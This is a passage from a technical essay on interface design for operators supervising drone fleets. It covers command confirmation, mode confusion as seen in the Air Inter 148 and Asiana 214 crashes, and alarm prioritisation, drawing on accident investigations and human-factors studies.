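Few control centres could spare 18 hours a day for re-entry. If only 500 of the 10,000 selections lead to commands that are both dangerous and irreversible, re-entry for those alone takes 55 minutes a day. At the same error rate, it prevents one error every five days. Preventing each error still takes 4.6 hours of re-entry, but every error prevented is serious. Operators also see the prompt less often, so they are less likely to answer it by habit.

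However, most wrong selections then get no prompt. In the emergency-department study that The Hospitalist (2015) summarises, medications made up 21% of cancelled orders, diagnostic procedures 41%, and nursing and other orders the rest. A check on medication orders alone would have missed about four-fifths of these events. Designers should choose which commands to check by considering what would happen if each one went to the wrong unit, because an order that looks routine can still be dangerous for the wrong patient.

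The table below gives a starting point. It is based on the reasoning above, since no trial has compared these combinations.

| If the command goes to the wrong drone | Example | Check to use |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to reverse | Small change to a survey route | Clear name and camera view, with undo |
| Little harm, hard to reverse | Deleting one drone's stored survey images | One confirmation that names the drone, or keep the images for a day so that undo still works |
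| Serious harm, but time to reverse it | Sending home the drone that is covering for a faulty one | A short hold, a message naming the drone, and undo |
| Serious harm, impossible to reverse | Releasing a load or shutting down motors in flight | Re-entry from the original request, plus a second person if there is time |

An emergency command may need a different check. If drone 4 has sixty seconds of battery left, waiting for a second person to confirm the command could be more dangerous than a small risk of selecting the wrong drone. The link from drone 4's warning to its controls can serve as the check instead. Commands that are safe for any drone, such as holding position in clear airspace, should need no confirmation.

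Once a check is in use, the centre should look for signs that operators are confirming out of habit. If they dismiss a confirmation prompt faster than anyone could read the name in it, the prompt probably isn't preventing many errors. Supervisors can also compare how often operators cancel at the prompt with how often they reverse a command afterwards. If operators almost never cancel but still reverse many commands, the centre should remove the prompt or use it for fewer commands.

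## Showing which mode each unit is in

An operator can select drone 7, confirm its name and still send the wrong command, because a click that turns a drone in one mode adds a stop to its route in another. Checking the drone's identity doesn't catch this error, so the operator also needs to know which mode the drone is in. In two airliner crashes, trained crews seem either not to have known which mode was active or to have misunderstood what it did, even though a display in front of them named it.

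### Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg began its final descent in the right place but at about four times the intended rate. It hit a mountain about a minute later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

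The autopilot accepted descent commands in two modes. In flight path angle mode the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode the pilot set a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and window, which showed rates in hundreds of feet per minute. A setting of "-3.3" therefore meant a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant a steep one of 3,300 feet per minute. The letters naming the mode were a third of the size of the digits, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front.

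The investigators established that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode from the final turn until the crash. They could not establish why, partly because no recorder stored what the panel showed. They judged two explanations "quite probable":

- The crew believed that the autopilot was in angle mode. The captain had either forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button, an identical one beside the knob that switched the altitude display between feet and metres.
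- The captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" because he remembered the number from his briefing, without checking what it meant.

Only the first of these is a mode error. In the second, the captain had the right mode in mind but entered the wrong number. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a later summary of the accident, calls it "highly probable" that the crew selected the wrong mode by mistake. The investigators were less certain. They could not rule out a fault in the panel, but considered it unlikely.

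Based on incident reports, crews appear to have confused the two modes without noticing for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The investigators estimated that a panel fault would corrupt the setting about once in a million hours. Both figures are rough, and the second comes from a single faulty panel. If the first is right, crews would have made this mistake about 14 times in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992.

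At least two earlier incidents closely matched the mode-error explanation. In both, a ground-proximity alarm warned the crew, but Air Inter's A320 had no such alarm. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about these incidents. One airline had already banned its pilots from using angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training it thought they needed.

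The pilots had several chances to notice the steep descent. But they were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The main flight display didn't show the descent value they had set. Its guidance bars were probably centred, the usual sign that all is well, because the autopilot was accurately following the wrong command. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before the crash, apparently because the aircraft was speeding up, but did not question why it was speeding up.

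### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 lost too much speed while approaching San Francisco and struck a seawall. Three passengers died. The aircraft's autothrottle, which can adjust engine power to hold a chosen speed, was no longer doing so.

*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), explains how the aircraft's autothrottle entered a mode in which it does not control speed. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The autopilot began to climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on its panel. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to the mode that does not control speed, called HOLD.

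None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the engines were still at idle and the speed was falling, but it was then 137 knots, exactly right for the approach, so a glance at the speed alone would have been reassuring. At about 200 feet the crew realised they were too low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

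The NTSB's list of causes includes the pilot unintentionally turning off automatic speed control and the crew monitoring airspeed poorly. The board also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. Military Aerospace reported in 2014 that Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had relied too much on automation without fully understanding how its parts interacted.

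Other 777 pilots already knew about the problem and informally called it the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change, according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014). The article describes the autothrottle as disengaging, but by the NTSB's account it changed to another mode. A mode change is harder to interpret than a system that is off, and a pilot could easily take "HOLD" to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed.

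### Why automation surprises its operators

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots use cockpit automation, called events like these automation surprises. They argued that these surprises happen when the automation changes modes without a direct command from the pilot, the display gives weak feedback about the change, and the pilot doesn't know the system well enough to predict it.

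*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation from Boeing's research programme by one of the company's human factors specialists, describes similar problems. It lists gaps in pilots' knowledge, including how the automation controls climbs and descents and when it can mislead them. Training covered the basics, and airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, which was difficult because the aircraft gave them little feedback on the automation's state. Pilots also selected modes on one panel but had to check them on a separate display.

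Automatic mode changes are common. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes an experiment by Björklund and others in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. Over twelve one-hour flights, pilots made 247 mode changes and the automation made 171, or about 14 per flight.

### How often pilots look at the mode

Björklund's team also tracked the pilots' eyes. Pilots looked at the mode display within ten seconds after 47% of the mode changes, and within twenty seconds after another 13%. They never looked at it after the remaining 40%. They checked their own changes about as often as the automation's.

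The pilot flying checked 56% of changes and the other pilot 65%, so the 40% is apparently an average for one pilot. If two pilots missed changes independently at these rates, they would both miss the same change about 15% of the time, but a lone drone operator has no second pilot to catch missed changes.

Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens ran a more demanding test with twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew a simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The pilots looked at the mode displays only 2.5% of the time, and their glances there averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same screen. They looked much longer at speed, height and other direct measures of what the aircraft was doing.

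Three times during each flight, the researchers changed the mode display to show a mode that didn't fit the situation. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the false mode. A pilot noticed that the mode was wrong in only one of these 30 to 36 cases.

This result probably exaggerates the danger of a real wrong mode. The researchers changed only the display, so the aircraft kept flying normally, and a pilot who checked its speed and height would have found nothing wrong. Another part of the flight was more realistic. After the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to VNAV ALT mode, in which the aircraft would not begin its descent on its own. Only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. With so few pilots, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%, but even at the upper end, most pilots would not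 correct the mode in time.

Other studies in Sarter's review suggest that pilots take in little from the mode display. When Diez and others interrupted five pilots during simulated flights, the pilots remembered speed and altitude well, but often could say only that some mode was engaged, not which one. In a NASA experiment with ten crews, by contrast, the pilot flying looked at the mode display about every 9.5 seconds on average. How often pilots look therefore varies widely between studies, and looking often doesn't guarantee that they understand the display.

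### Why a glance does not prove awareness

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) later warned against treating eye movements as proof of awareness. They returned to the 16 pilots who did not correct VNAV ALT. Nine of these pilots had looked at the mode. They may not have taken it in, or they may have read it correctly without knowing that it would prevent the descent. Many were surprised when the aircraft stayed at its cruising altitude. A more noticeable label might help a pilot who missed the mode, but one who read it without understanding it needs training or a label that describes the effect.

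Eye tracking can also be wrong about what pilots notice. Pilots can notice a fast-changing speed or altitude scale from the corner of their eye without the tracker recording a look. Or they may look at the right display while thinking about a radio message or something unrelated to the flight.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. The best of that evidence is usually what the pilot does when the right action depends on the mode. Evaluators can also listen to what pilots tell each other, or briefly hide the display and ask for a value it showed. Artificial questions may lead people to watch the display more closely than usual, so questions should fit into the normal work where possible.

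For a drone display, the tester could hide the mode labels and ask, "What will drone 7 do if you press Resume?" This tests whether the operator knows which mode the drone is in and understands what that mode does. If the answer is wrong, the tester can ask again with the label visible. An operator who then answers correctly had probably missed or forgotten the mode, while one who is still wrong doesn't understand it.

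Ordinary operators should test a new display, some in their first weeks and some who have used it long enough to develop habits. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators criticised the A320's certification for relying on the first impressions of test pilots, who knew the aircraft better than ordinary crews and had a different job.

### Finding ambiguous modes before anyone uses them

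Some ambiguities are easier to find through formal mode analysis than in a simulator. The analysis compares a complete description of the machine with the simpler model an operator would form from its display and manual. The table below describes an invented drone that has four internal states but only three mode labels on its display (PLAN, HOLD and HOME).

| Drone's actual state | Label shown | After operator presses Hold | After operator presses Resume | After a brief loss of radio link |
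|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following its plan | PLAN | Holding by command | Following its plan | Holding after lost link |
| Holding by command | HOLD | Holding by command | Following its plan | Holding after lost link |
| Holding after lost link | HOLD | Holding after lost link | **Returning home** | Holding after lost link |
| Returning home | HOME | Holding by command | Following its plan | Returning home |

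For each combination of label and event, the analyst checks whether the event takes every state with that label to the same next label. Only one combination fails this check. When the display shows HOLD and the operator presses Resume, the drone may continue its plan or go home, and the operator can't predict which from the display.

Suppose the operator presses Hold, the radio link drops for a moment, and the operator then presses Resume. The display shows HOLD throughout, so the operator can't see that the drone's state has changed. The drone flies home, and the operator may think they pressed the wrong button. The designer can fix this by giving the third state its own label, such as LINK LOST, or by making Resume do the same thing in both states.

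A real system may have too many states to check by hand, but a program called a model checker can search every sequence of events that the description allows. The description has to include changes that the automation makes itself and conditions that are easy to overlook. On the 777, switching off both flight directors (which display steering guidance) at the same time would have reset the autothrottle, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. A table with a single event called "flight director off" would miss the difference between switching off one and switching off both at once.

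Formal analysis shows whether a display gives enough information, but not whether anyone will read it. The A320's panel would pass if the analyst assumed that pilots read the small letters beside the digits, but fail if the analyst assumed that a hurried pilot reads only "33". The analysis is therefore worth running twice, first with everything on the display and then with only what people are likely to notice. Eye tracking and tests with operators can help analysts decide what to include in the second run.

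### What changes with many units

If each of *n* units can be in any of *m* modes, the fleet has *m*ⁿ possible combinations of modes. Twelve drones with the three labels above have 3¹², or 531,441, which is too many to test them all with human operators.

If the drones don't affect one another, the operator only has to keep track of twelve modes, one per drone, rather than half a million combinations. The combinations matter when drones share airspace or tasks, or when one command goes to several drones. If ten drones are holding by command and two are holding after a lost link, "Resume all" sends ten back to work and two home. Before the operator confirms, the display should show "10 will resume their plans, 2 will return home".

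Even twelve modes are hard to keep track of. If the operator is wrong about each drone's mode only 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of being wrong about at least one of the twelve at any moment is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If each drone changed modes by itself as often as the simulated airliners in Björklund's experiment, the operator would face 171 automatic changes an hour, or one every 21 seconds.

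The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that pilots always be able to answer three questions: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. An operator supervising twelve drones would need 36 answers, so a display should show them for each drone instead of relying on the operator's memory. Displays for software agents should do the same, because an agent's permission settings are also modes.

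### Comparing the remedies

Designers can reduce the number of modes, show the mode on each unit, show it where the operator enters a command, or alert the operator when a unit changes modes without a command. The table compares how these remedies might have worked in the two crashes. Its entries are judgements based on the investigations, not test results.

| Remedy | Air Inter 148 | Asiana 214 | Main drawback |
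|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer modes | Would have removed the confusion if the panel had only one descent mode | Might have helped if the autothrottle had no mode that left speed uncontrolled | Operators lose a function they may need |
| Mode shown on the unit | Already present, but the crew may not have read it | Already present, but the crew missed it | The operator has to look and understand |
| Mode shown at the point of command | Likely to help, since "-3300" looks very different from "-3.3" | Little help, because the pilot was moving levers, not entering a speed | Works only when the operator gives a command |
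| Alert for an uncommanded change | No help, because the mode probably never changed | Would have helped only if HOLD counted as uncommanded | Frequent alerts become easy to ignore |

Of these remedies, only reducing the number of modes doesn't depend on the operator's attention. The student experiment with soft controls recorded just one mode confusion, but many of its controls may have had only one mode. Designers should ask whether operators would miss each mode. If operators use direct command on a survey drone only in emergencies, selecting a point on the map could always add a stop to the plan, with a separate control for an immediate turn.

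A necessary mode is usually best shown next to the command. According to the FAA, the A320's display was changed after the Strasbourg crash to show all four digits of a vertical speed. This would probably help with both of the "quite probable" explanations, because a pilot who wants 3.3 degrees, or remembers "33", is unlikely to accept 3300. The FAA gives no error rates from before and after the change.

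A drone display can also show what will happen. In the example above, the button could read "Resume plan" or "Return home" instead of "Resume". When the operator points at the map, a label by the cursor could read "Turn here now" or "Add stop". The operator then doesn't have to remember what each mode does. This kind of display might have helped the pilots who saw VNAV ALT but did not act on it.

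Labels on the drones themselves are still useful when the operator is monitoring and not about to send a command. Pilots look mostly at what the aircraft is doing, so a line on the map showing where the drone will go next may work better than an abbreviation. On a crowded map, a designer might mark only the drones that aren't following their plans, but then a drone that should have left its plan and didn't would look normal. So after the operator commands a mode change, the display should show, for example, "Hold requested" until the drone confirms the change, and a warning if it doesn't.

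The display should also highlight a mode change until the operator selects the drone or acknowledges the change. On the A320, a white box appeared around a new mode for ten seconds. In Björklund's experiment, pilots took between ten and twenty seconds to look at 13% of the mode changes, and by then a box like that would have disappeared. An operator who is busy with another drone may take even longer.

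Alerting the operator only to uncommanded changes would have cut the number of alerts in that experiment from 418 to 171. "Uncommanded" needs a careful definition. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle changed to HOLD because the pilot moved the thrust levers, and in the 747 experiment the pilots' own altitude entry led to VNAV ALT. Software that treated any change after an operator's input as commanded would not alert the operator in either case. It should compare the new mode with the one the operator asked for, and alert the operator if the difference affects safety.

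Some errors involve no mode change, so the display also needs warnings based on what the unit is doing. The NTSB recommended an airspeed warning for the 777 that accounts for the phase of flight, AirlineReporter says. The French investigators calculated that a ground proximity alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before the Strasbourg crash. An average crew would have needed about 13 of those seconds to react and stop the descent, but the investigators noted that crews sometimes dismiss such an alarm because they are convinced everything is normal.

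## Setting alarms so that an overdue one stands out

Each warning on a display makes the others easier to miss. An operator can easily see drone 4's sixty-second battery warning when it is the only one on the screen, but may overlook it among thirty notices that drones have reached their waypoints. Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades. When alarms were lights on a wall panel, each one took up space and wiring, so engineers often had to remove an old alarm to add a new one. Computer control made alarms almost free, and some installers habitually set them at 20% and 80% of an instrument's range.

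Most of the industry's efforts to undo this now follow EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use engineering equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both start from the principle that an alarm should require the operator to act.

### Deciding what deserves an alarm

A plant team reviews its alarms one at a time, usually with an operator in the room. For each one, the team takes these steps:

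1. Write down what the operator must do. If there is nothing to do, remove the alarm and record the event in a log or show it as ordinary status.
2. Work out the deadline, which is the last moment at which the operator's action can still prevent the harm.
3. Write down what happens if nobody acts.
4. Set the priority from the consequence and the deadline.
5. Once the system is running, count the alarms each operator receives, and review the most frequent ones again.

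The table applies the first four steps to the drone survey, with invented deadlines.

| Event | Operator's action | Deadline | If nobody acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery too low to get home | Choose a landing site | 60 seconds | Drone comes down wherever it is | High priority |
| Airspace on the route is about to close | Reroute the drone | 10 minutes | Drone enters closed airspace | Medium priority |
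| Camera stops recording | Repeat part of the survey | 30 minutes | Drone has to fly again tomorrow | Low priority |
| Drone reaches a waypoint | None | None | Nothing | Log entry, no alarm |

Setting priorities this way stops each engineer from marking their own alarms as urgent. A common target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half the alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps the operator decide which to handle first.

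The second step can also show that an alarm is the wrong solution. If a fault leaves only 20 seconds to respond, the designer can't rely on an operator who may need 30, as pilots in the NASA simulation did for the second of two alerts. The software should act first, then show the operator what it did.

### Alarm rates and floods

ISA-18.2 suggests an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, and gives two in ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood is usually defined as starting when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. EEMUA 191 uses similar figures, and rates fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than a hundred as excessive.

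A fleet operator should adjust these benchmarks from industrial practice, because a refinery alarm may take several minutes to deal with, while rerouting a drone takes perhaps fifteen seconds. The ten-minute window is worth keeping because a daily average can hide a flood of alarms. An operator who gets 144 alarms in a day averages one every ten minutes, even if a hundred arrive together.

One of the best-known alarm floods happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the plant, and about five hours later an explosion injured 26 people. Liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid escaped into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum until a pipe failed.

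HSE's full investigation report records 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators. Split evenly, that is 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes, about twelve times the rate that defines a flood. At ten seconds per alarm, handling them all would have taken 46 minutes of work, but the operators had only 22 minutes between them. The flood hid the most important problem, which was liquid building up in the flare system.

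Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says that excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also lists a shut valve that was displayed as open, graphics that gave no overview of the process, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

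The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) says the lessons from the explosion include documenting a response for every alarm and limiting the total number of alarms to what one operator can effectively monitor. It also recommends that a critical high level in a flare drum promptly start the removal of liquid.

A single fault can set off a flood of alarms in a drone fleet. If a radio mast fails, twelve drones might each raise alarms for the lost link, old position data and a late arrival, giving the operator 36 alarms. The display should combine them into one alarm, such as "Radio link lost: 12 drones", and list the drones by name underneath. But the software must not include drone 4's battery warning in that group, because it needs a different action and has a shorter deadline.

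### How many alarms are true

An alarm can have a clear action and a sensible deadline and still be false most of the time. Suppose software checks each drone's battery once a minute, and one check in 1,000 occurs during a real fault. The software detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of checks of healthy batteries.

In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the software detects 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 2% of the other 99,900 checks, or 1,998 times. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are true, which is about 4.5%. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value. With *p* for the frequency of faults, *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

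- positive predictive value = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The result is low because healthy batteries outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. A designer can increase it by setting the software to require stronger evidence for an alarm, but the software then misses more faults. The table shows this trade-off for the same sensor, assuming that readings from healthy and faulty batteries follow normal curves with equal spread, as in the signal detection measures used earlier.

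| False-alarm rate | Faults detected, out of 100 | Faults missed | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 2% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 87 | 13 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 27 | 100 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 49 | 51 | 10 | 83% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% removes about 1,900 false alarms but causes 22 more missed faults, or one for every 86 false alarms removed. If the operator needs 15 seconds to dismiss a false alarm, 86 of them take about 21 minutes. Losing a drone is probably worse than losing 21 minutes of an operator's time, so if the operator's time is the only concern, the designer should keep the more sensitive setting.

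The designer also has to consider the alarm rate. Twelve drones have 720 battery checks an hour. At the 2% setting, the operator receives about 15 battery alarms an hour, or 2.5 every ten minutes, which is above the maximum that ISA-18.2 treats as manageable. At 0.1%, the operator receives little more than one an hour, but the software misses a fault about every five hours instead of every 28.

Better evidence can improve both figures. If the software requires two bad readings in a row before sounding an alarm, and errors in the two readings are independent, it detects 90% of faults and about 69% of its alarms are true. The errors may not be independent, since a faulty sensor can be wrong every time. The second reading also takes a minute to arrive, and drone 4 has only a minute, so the software would have to check more often after one bad reading.

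### Whether operators stop responding

People may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested this with 32 students who did a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid watched for system failures. When the aid gave many false alarms, students responded less readily to its alarms. They also trusted it less when it was silent, so they spent more effort checking for failures themselves. When the aid missed many failures, students mainly trusted it less when it was silent. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did.

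That result favours a less sensitive alarm, but the calculation of the operator's time favours a more sensitive one. Evidence from air traffic control suggests that the cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. Controllers' radar displays raise a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined about 500 such alerts from US centres that handle aircraft between airports and found that nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly to them. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

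Controllers near airports also leave many alerts unanswered. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) summarises Allendoerfer and others' 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts. Controllers in airport areas didn't respond to 44% of alerts, and none of those cases led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where they did act, they had done so before the alert.

The NTSB also reports an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. A nuisance alert isn't necessarily false. If both of the study's figures apply to airport areas, only about 18% of alerts there came before the controller acted. The other 82% would have given the controller no new information or needed no action, and many of those could have been correct but late.

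Controllers watch the traffic continuously and can often judge a conflict for themselves. An operator with twelve drones can't watch every battery, so they have less information for judging whether an alarm is true. The students' results may therefore be a better guide to drone alarms than the controllers', although the students had far less training and faced no real consequences.

Some controllers describe tuning alerts out. After a fatal collision at North Las Vegas in 2022, the tower controller told investigators he didn't recall hearing a conflict alert, according to AVweb's *NTSB Final Report In On Fatal 2022 North Las Vegas Collision*. He called the alert "white noise" because it sounded so often. He also said he was fatigued that day, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

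### The alert before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. A conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the NTSB (2026).

One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He responded about six seconds after the alert, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He asked the Army crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. A crew member pressed a microphone switch during that instruction and blocked much of it, so the crew never received it.

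In testimony on the accident, the NTSB (2026) concluded that the controller should have issued a safety alert, giving one or both crews the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or a climb. Either crew could have acted on it immediately to avoid the collision. The investigators suggest that he asked a question instead because he had little time and a full safety alert takes more thought to compose.

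The accident is weak evidence for the cry-wolf effect, because the controller noticed the alert and answered it fairly quickly. The NTSB's concern about desensitisation still seems reasonable. Radar replays showed five conflict alerts in the last 18 minutes, and controllers said that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths or continued after they had dealt with the conflict. The tower supervisor didn't recall this alert, although he had been working for more than four hours and was probably less attentive by then.

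The accident is better evidence for giving alarms different priorities. Three algorithms can trigger a conflict alert, some based on where an aircraft is and others on where it is going. The controller sees and hears the same alert from all three, whether the aircraft are about to collide or are already turning apart, and has to judge the severity alone. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, says clearer cues about severity would reduce mental effort and improve response time.

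A drone display could also help the operator respond to an alarm. Drone 4's battery alarm could open with the three nearest safe landing sites already marked on the map, so that the operator only has to choose one. This is a design judgement, not an NTSB finding, but it removes a step similar to the one the Washington controller left out.

### Visual alerts

Even a true alarm with the right priority fails if the operator doesn't see it. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, compared five visual alerts on a large simulated radar screen. Thirty air traffic control specialists, mostly engineers but including five controllers, guided one aircraft along a route and clicked on any other aircraft that had an alert beside it. The alerts always appeared well away from the guided aircraft. Each design appeared 240 times, and an alert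 counted as missed if the participant didn't click on it within about 20 seconds.

| Alert | Missed | Effect on guiding the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Static coloured text | 20 of 240 | Little disruption |
| Blinking coloured text | 21 of 240 | Little disruption |
| Yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label | None | Little disruption |
| Circles closing in on the aircraft | None | Significantly less accurate than with blinking text or chevrons |
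| Rest of the screen darkens and the aircraft's symbol shakes | None | Significantly less accurate than with either kind of text or chevrons |

French controllers already used static text for minor warnings and blinking text for possible collisions. Participants missed the two about equally often, so blinking did not make the more urgent alert stand out. They also took about three seconds longer to respond to text than to the other designs. Imbert and colleagues recommend the chevrons, which were large and moved with an uneven, popping motion but did not change the rest of the screen.

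The miss rates of about 8% are probably lower than they would be on a real shift, because participants received two alerts a minute, expected them, and were told to put them first. Zero misses in 240 is also consistent with a true miss rate of about 1%, or more if some people are much worse at noticing alerts than others. Nobody tested two alerts at once, but participants said that the darkened screen would make a double alert hard to manage, which rules out darkening for most fleet displays.

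Chevrons are a good choice for drone 4's battery warning if drone 4 is on the screen. If the operator has moved the map elsewhere, the display needs an arrow at its edge or something like the closing circles, which lead the eye towards the alert. Low-priority alarms can stay as coloured text, because if every alarm pulses, the high-priority ones will be no easier to pick out than blinking text was.

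### Sound and touch

An operator can hear an alarm without looking at the screen. *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Graham and Cummings, 2007) reports an experiment in which 44 military participants supervised one simulated drone and then four, or the reverse. The analysis used data from 39 of them. Participants had to correct drones that drifted off course and respond when a drone was going to reach a target late. For each kind of problem, a participant heard either a single beep or a continuous sound. The continuous sound for drifting changed gradually as the drone moved further off course.

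Participants corrected drifting drones faster with the continuous sound. But when a beep signaled late arrivals, participants who heard the continuous sound responded to late arrivals more slowly than the other groups did, apparently because it drowned out the beep. This problem disappeared when both sounds were continuous, because the late-arrival sound went on until the participant dealt with it.

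The late-arrival beep lasted only about 18 milliseconds, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer or repeated beep would fail. Sixteen participants asked for something more than a simple beep. No participant missed a late arrival altogether. Graham and Cummings credit this partly to the visual display, where the target's symbol moved and changed colour. Several participants, including Air Force pilots, didn't want to hear continuous noise for hours every day, and a session of little more than an hour is too short to show whether they would get used to it or turn it off.

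Alerts that operators feel don't compete with radio traffic. In *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) report a small pilot study with the same tasks and four drones. A wristband buzzed when a drone went off course, and a vest inflated when one was going to be late. The 12 people whose data they used, mostly members of their own laboratory, responded to drifting 2.46 seconds faster when the buzzing was continuous and grew stronger with the error. They responded to late arrivals 1.74 seconds faster when the vest squeezed for two seconds than when it squeezed until they responded.

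The result for the vest is fragile because the researchers excluded five responses of 34 to 42 seconds, four of them from the two-second condition. Including them would roughly cancel the 1.74-second advantage or even reverse it. A faulty vest probably caused some of the delays, but an alarm that the operator doesn't feel is a serious failure in use, and a short cue ends before the operator has another chance to notice it. Every participant had some kind of touch cue, so the study can't show whether touch is better than a visual display alone.

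Most participants preferred a single buzz on the wrist, though they did better with the continuous one. They also couldn't tell the vest's three priority levels apart. Several suggested a compromise in which the wristband stays still until a drone passes a limit, then buzzes harder as the error grows. That would suit a gradual problem such as drift. For an event with a deadline, such as drone 4's battery warning, the best choice from these experiments seems to be pulsing chevrons with a clear sound that repeats until the operator responds.

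### When nobody answers

The operator will still sometimes be busy with drone 7 when drone 4's warning appears. The display should show the time left on every alarm that has a deadline, as a shrinking bar or a countdown in seconds, so that the operator can compare a new alarm with one that has been waiting. A list in order of arrival doesn't show which alarm to handle first, since the newest may be the most urgent.

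Many systems let the operator silence an alarm by acknowledging it. The countdown should keep running afterward. An operator who silences drone 4's alarm and returns to drone 7 may forget drone 4, and this lapse is more likely if nothing on the screen reminds them. The alarm should sound again if the operator hasn't chosen a landing site after a short time, and should clear only when drone 4 confirms the new command.

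If the first operator doesn't act, the software can offer the alarm to someone else, but it must leave that person enough time to respond. Suppose drone 4 needs 10 seconds to reach a landing site, and the second person needs 15 seconds to notice the alarm and 15 to choose the site. The software must then hand over the alarm with at least 40 seconds left.

| Time left | What the software does if nobody has chosen a site |
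|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Shows pulsing chevrons and a countdown, and plays a sound |
| 50 seconds | Repeats the sound |
| 40 seconds | Offers the alarm to a second person as well |
| 10 seconds | Sends drone 4 to the nearest landing site approved before the flight |
| 0 seconds | Marks the alarm as overdue and keeps it on both screens until someone confirms where drone 4 is |

These times are invented, and a real team should base its own on slow responses, not average ones. The first operator has 20 seconds alone, which is enough for most single alerts in the NASA simulation but not for the second of two, so the alarm would tend to move to another person just when the first operator is overloaded. The second person should have to accept the alarm, and both screens should show who has it. Otherwise each may assume the other is dealing with it, or both may send drone 4 a command.

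The automatic action at ten seconds is a safe default, the least harmful thing the drone can do without instructions. This differs from management by exception in the MIT experiment, where a drone continued with an attack if the operator did not respond. Each alarm needs its own default, because holding position is suitable for a drone that has lost its link but not for one with an empty battery. At Milford Haven, the safe default would have been to shut the unit down.

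If only 4.5% of battery alarms are true and the default is to land when nobody answers, the software lands about 21 healthy drones for every faulty one. The designer should therefore require stronger evidence for landing than for sounding the alarm, for example a second reading from a different sensor. A less disruptive default, such as turning towards home early, can rely on weaker evidence.

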